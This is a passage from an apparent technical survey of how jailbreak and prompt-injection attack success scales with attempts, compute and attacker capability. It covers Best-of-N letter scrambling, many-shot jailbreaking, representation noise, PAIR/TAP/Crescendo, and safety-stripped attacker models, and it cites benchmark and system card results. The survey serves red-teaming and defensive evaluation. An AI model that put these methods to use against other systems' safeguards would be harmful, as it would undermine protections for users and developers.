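The choice of unit can also favour one attacker over another. An injection that combines five techniques counts towards all five, so an attacker that writes long, mixed injections can reach high coverage with few successes. On IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios, PIMiner's injections contained an average of 5.2 techniques and AutoPI's 1.6. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8. But when a mixed injection works, it isn't clear which of its techniques mattered, or whether any would work alone.

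PIAtlas also does not distinguish injections by where they appear or by what the attacker wants the agent to do. The same sentence in a calendar invitation and in a web page counts as one technique, even if an agent trusts its user's calendar more. Anthropic's experience with pasted text suggests that where an injection appears can matter as much as its wording.

When hardening an agent, it is useful to know whether training it to resist one attack also makes it resist another. If it does, the two attacks expose the same weakness, however different they look. Wallace and colleagues come close to testing this by replaying attacks across nine defenders, since an attack that fails to transfer must depend on something particular to its original target. PIPETTE's experiments also measure the effect on a trained defender, but they compare whole collections of attacks, so they can't show which strategies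 made the difference.

Damianakis and Psounis don't train a defender. They leave to future work a comparison in which developers give several agents equal training, one on AutoPI's attacks and the others on attacks from competing methods. The developers would then test every agent against new adaptive attacks. Until someone runs this comparison, AutoPI's wider coverage is a plausible reason to expect a stronger defence from training on its attacks, but the 84.1% success rate of Climbing the Hill is a reason to include that method's attacks in the training data too.

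## How success grows with attempts, compute and attacker strength

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the attackers had different budgets. An attacker can break more cases by increasing any of four things:

| What increases | Example with the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Attempts per case | The attacker writes 100 drafts of the invitation instead of one |
| Reasoning or revision per attempt | The attacker studies the last trajectory before it writes the next draft |
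| Attacker training | The attacker practises on thousands of other cases beforehand |
| Attacker capability relative to the target | A stronger language model writes the drafts |

Making more attempts mainly requires more runs of the target, while reasoning for longer uses more of the attacker's tokens. Training the attacker takes a lot of compute up front but adds little to the compute needed for each case. A more capable attacker usually costs more per token, and a developer testing its best model may have no stronger model to attack it with.

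### Why progress slows on a mixed set of cases

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives the chance of breaking one case in N independent attempts. Applying it to a whole benchmark with a single average p assumes that every case is equally hard. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead let p vary from case to case according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to

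p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1)

and its mean is a/(a + b). When a is small, many cases have success rates close to zero.

A case with success rate p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. The share of cases still unbroken is the average of this over all cases:

U(N) = E[(1 − p)^N] = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

Here B(a, b) is the area under the curve p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) between 0 and 1. Multiplying that curve by (1 − p)^N only raises its second exponent, so the average is a ratio of two such areas. For large N the ratio simplifies to

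U(N) ≈ C · N^(−a), with C = Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The unbroken share therefore falls as a power of N, whereas with equally hard cases it would fall exponentially.

The table compares Beta(0.5, 1), whose mean is one third, with a set in which every case has a success rate of exactly one third.

| Attempts | Unbroken, Beta(0.5, 1) | Unbroken, equal difficulty | Average success rate of the cases left in the Beta set |
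|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 20% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 8.8% | practically 0 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | practically 0 | 0.05% |

As the last column shows, growth slows because early attempts break the easy cases, leaving later attempts with cases that are much harder than average. After N failures, the remaining cases have a mean success rate of a/(a + b + N).

To halve the unbroken share, the attacker needs 2^(1/a) times as many attempts. That is four times as many when a is 0.5 and 32 times as many when a is 0.2. Feng and colleagues describe a small value of a as a sign that risk grows quickly with N, but under their formula it means that risk grows slowly.

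### The power law in Best-of-N Jailbreaking

The early evidence for this pattern came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The attack scrambles letters, changes capitalisation and adds typing errors at random, with no strategy, then sends the altered request to the model. It made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. People reviewed every response that the classifier flagged.

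Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and to 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o the figures were 50% and 89%. The results for most models roughly followed

−log(success rate) = c · N^(−a)

with c and a fitted separately for each model. When the success rate is close to 1, its negative logarithm nearly equals the unbroken share, so this is almost the same law as the one from the Beta distribution. The two points for each model imply an exponent of about 0.28 for Claude and 0.39 for GPT-4o. If the law continued to hold, going from 10,000 to 100,000 attempts would raise the success rate on Claude only from 78% to about 88%.

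Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the same data to check where the power law comes from. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. The power law appeared only in the average across requests. They proved that, under mild assumptions, it appears if and only if the density of success rates near zero follows a power law. The exception, Llama 3 8B, is consistent with this result. The attack broke it on every request within the budget, so there was no long tail of very hard requests, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

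### Forecasts from a small number of attempts

Feng and colleagues used the Beta model to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per request. Their preferred formula starts from the observed success rate S(n) after n attempts:

predicted S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^a

If an attacker has broken half the cases after 100 attempts and a is 0.5, for example, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000.

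The tests covered three jailbreak methods, two target models and two judges, and the forecast had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler forecast, which plugs each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of attempts, had a mean error of 12.04 points. The simpler forecast is less accurate because a request with no success in 100 attempts gets a p of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed.

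The results also show that the ranking of attacks depends on the number of attempts, so testers who measure only single attempts may choose an attack that is weaker over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attacker called ADV-LLM beat random text changes on the first attempt but had fallen behind by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 75% of the requests, compared with 93% for random changes.

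### Whether the exponent stays constant

Results from a later test conflict with the fixed exponent. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters by adding random noise to their internal representations of 400 harmful requests. For two Qwen2.5 models, the experiment used up to 10,000 noisy versions of each request.

The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share by only a fifth when the exponent is 0.1, but by 99% when it is 2. Biroli attributes the rise to a roughly log-normal distribution of difficulty, which contains fewer extremely hard cases than a Beta distribution.

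Both models of difficulty were fitted to runs with up to 100 noisy versions per request, then used to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. Biroli's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's were off by 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 on the larger one. If the exponent does rise, a forecast that holds it constant will understate what an attacker can achieve with many attempts. Hughes and colleagues saw a hint of this, since their forecasts were too low for the models the attack eventually broke most often.

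The number of test cases also limits the range of attempts over which a curve is informative. Once the attacker has broken all but the hardest case, the curve depends only on that case and falls exponentially. In a set of 40 cases drawn from Beta(0.5, 1), the hardest would typically have a success rate of around 1 in 1,600, so results from many thousands of attempts would add little information about the distribution. Biroli argues that this effect explains the sudden speed-up that Halder and colleagues reported at large N.

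Biroli's evidence is more about the shape of the curve than about real harm. In a blind check, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags on the smaller model, but with 79% of a stricter judge's flags. Biroli's predictions still beat the Beta model's with the stricter judge. False alarms accumulate with attempts, which makes any curve measured by a judge weaker evidence of real harm.

### Attempts that repeat each other

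These formulas also assume that attempts are independent. If a tester sends the same attack 100 times to a model that always gives the same answer, the attack is no more likely to succeed than if it were sent once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that nearly all the responses differ.

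New wording usually helps more than sending the same text again. With 500 attempts at each request, Hughes and colleagues' random changes succeeded on 24% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.5 times the rate for resending the requests unchanged. Repetition still helps somewhat because a model's answers vary randomly. When Hughes and colleagues reused prompts that had worked once, only about 20% of the new answers were harmful. In Biroli's model, rerunning one noisy version is at first about as useful as making a new one. Based on the fitted values, the returns diminish after about six runs for the smaller Qwen model and eight or nine for the larger.

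*Depth, Not Breadth* also reports the expected number of queries to the first success. With M stored attempts on a case, of which k succeeded, this is

(M + 1) / (k + 1)

Four successes in 100 attempts give about 20 queries. The measure excludes cases with no success, so it can be low for an attack that quickly breaks a few easy cases but never breaks the rest. It should therefore be reported with the success rate.

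### Revision and training at equal budgets

An attacker can reduce the number of attempts needed by making each one more effective. Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. This reduced the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

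Revision also beat independent attempts when Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker the same number of queries for each approach. Both approaches improved with more queries, but revision's lead grew. However, progress from revision stalled in PAIR's long chains and in most of Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary searches.

Training the attacker raises its success rate further. In the environments from the 2025 contest, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries. It also tended to make more queries when the number was not fixed, so a comparison without a fixed query budget would mix the effects of better attacks and more queries.

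The test on ten data-theft tasks measured the budget in tokens instead. Each attacker worked through all ten tasks in a single run, carrying lessons from one to the next and choosing which to try next. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times and plotted tasks broken against total tokens used. The two curves separated only on the hard tasks, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that training made no difference. Ten tasks are too few to say how large the difference is, but the pattern fits the Beta model, in which large budgets go mostly to hard cases.

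### The capability gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They used four jailbreak methods, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts for each. They first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their safety training, so that refusals wouldn't distort the results. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

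An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. For a fixed target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the two scores:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). The median curve across targets was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 · gap − 0.79

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
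|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to Qwen2.5 targets also predicted results well for Gemini and OpenAI reasoning models that were not used in the fit. But four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their capability scores implied. The researchers suspect that these models had unusually heavy safety training, and left them out of the median curve. A target's general capability is therefore only a rough guide to how well it resists attacks.

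It is also a rough proxy for attacking skill. Training made Slingshot and GPT-Red far better attackers than the models they started from, without making either larger. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not capture such gains. Their curve describes attackers that work from a prompt, so a tester can't use it to conclude that a small trained model is harmless.

The same caution applies to their forecast for human red teamers. They treat a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, and predict that people will succeed less often as models pass that level. But people learn from each target and can use AI tools themselves.

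Attacker strength can also distort comparisons between search methods. With the same query budget, PAIR and TAP did better overall than Crescendo, and Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's strong original results to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. The judge mattered much less. When they kept PAIR's attacker fixed and changed the judge, the share of requests broken by at least one of 25 attempts hardly changed. A better judge only made the top-ranked attempt more likely to be one that worked. This result may not hold for beam search, which discards low-scoring drafts, because PAIR keeps them.

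### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that accompany a new model. The table compares several of these results with the rate that the single-attempt figure would imply if all cases were equally hard. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's reporting on the model's February 2026 system card, and the rest come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.

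| Target and test | One attempt | More attempts | Expected if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | practically 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
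| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

In every row, the observed rate is lower than it would be if all cases were equally difficult. For Opus 4.5, the gap grows from about 5 percentage points after ten attempts to 36 after 100. A tester who extrapolated from the single-attempt rate would have expected attacks to succeed in nearly every case.

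Rows from different benchmarks can't be compared because the tests differ too much. The newer Gray Swan benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that people wrote in a contest, chosen because they worked on several models. These attacks are fixed, so the figures don't measure an attacker that adapts to Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

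Fixed sets of attacks also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models were at or near the maximum score, and Wallace and colleagues report the same problem with commonly used robustness tests. A model with a perfect score on an old set can still be vulnerable to newer attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 contest, but 15 attempts from the newer set broke its most capable version, Sol, 20.0% of the time.

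Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In the table, "Thinking" means the target reasoned before it acted.

| Target | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 40 |
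| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5, without thinking | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 19 |

Opus 4.8 with thinking is the clearest example of uneven difficulty across scenarios. The attacker succeeded on 7.03% of attempts, so 200 attempts should have broken every scenario if all were equally difficult, but it never broke 17 of the 40. Its successes must have come largely from a smaller group of easy scenarios.

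A safeguard can also reduce one measure much more than the other. Anthropic added probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. On Opus 4.8 with thinking, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but the number of broken scenarios fell by only about a third, from 23 to 15. An attacker with 200 attempts can still break a scenario when most of the attempts that would have succeeded now fail.

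In browser tests, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the same attacker could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of such situations, at 95% confidence, and a stronger attacker could succeed in more.

### Queries, tokens and money

The ranking of two attackers can depend on how we measure the resources they use. Suppose one attacker makes random changes to the invitation and needs 100 runs of the office assistant to succeed. Another studies each trajectory with a language model and needs 20 runs, but uses 30,000 tokens per draft. Each run of the assistant takes 5,000 tokens, at $5 per million.

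| Cost of one success | Random changes | Revision by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the assistant | 100 | 20 |
| Assistant's tokens | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Attacker's tokens | almost none | 600,000 |
| Total tokens | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Cost if the attacker model costs $0.20 per million tokens | $2.50 | $0.62 |
| Cost if the attacker model costs $5 per million tokens | $2.50 | $3.50 |

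Revision uses fewer queries than random changes but more tokens. Which method is cheaper depends on the price of the attacker model. Longer agent runs would favour revision, because each query it avoids would then save more money.

The unit that matters depends on who is attacking. An outsider may care most about queries because, as Anthropic points out, every attempt on a live service adds to the risk of detection. A developer can query its own model freely and will care more about compute. Money is the natural unit for judging whether an attack is worthwhile to a criminal, but prices change quickly. Hughes and colleagues' 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost only $9, so almost anyone could afford their attack.

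Query counts don't measure how long the attacker reasons. Token counts give equal weight to tokens from small and large models, and they can omit part of the work, such as the ranking calls in Jao and Lampinen's token-matched audits.

### Why a curve doesn't carry over to the next target

Feng and colleagues stress that a fitted exponent applies only to one combination of attacker, target, judge and test cases. A new model can change both the average difficulty of the cases and how much difficulty varies among them. For example, every case might have a success rate of 2% against model X, while against model Y a fifth of the cases have a success rate of 50% and the rest 0.01%.

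| Attempts per case | Success on X | Success on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 20.8% |

Y looks five times as vulnerable after one attempt but is far safer after 100. Biroli found differences in spread this large in practice, with difficulty varying about three times as widely on a logarithmic scale for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as for the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family.

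The same model's attack success curve can also differ greatly between settings. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but in a graphical interface, attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. That percentage matches 11 out of 14, so the test may have had very few scenarios, but even then the difference is too large to be due to chance.

An attacker's success against the models it was trained on is also a poor guide to its success against others. ADV-LLM learned to attack Llama 3 and, by one judge's count, succeeded on every request against Llama 3.1 8B within 1,000 attempts, but on only 75% against GPT-4.1-mini. Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them against other GPT versions. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions. Anthropic's results with Shade have a similar limit, because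 the attacker was optimised against previous models and then used on the new ones. Some of Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 could come from that mismatch, and an attacker trained on Opus 5 might succeed in more than 13 scenarios.

When attempts are independent, a tester can measure a new curve with fairly few requests. When Feng and colleagues used only 40 of their 159 requests, their mean error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points, which is still small. No comparable shortcut exists for an attacker that revises its drafts, because each result changes the chance that the next attempt will succeed. For tree search, evolutionary search or GPT-Red, the tester has to run the attacker on the new target at the budget being tested.
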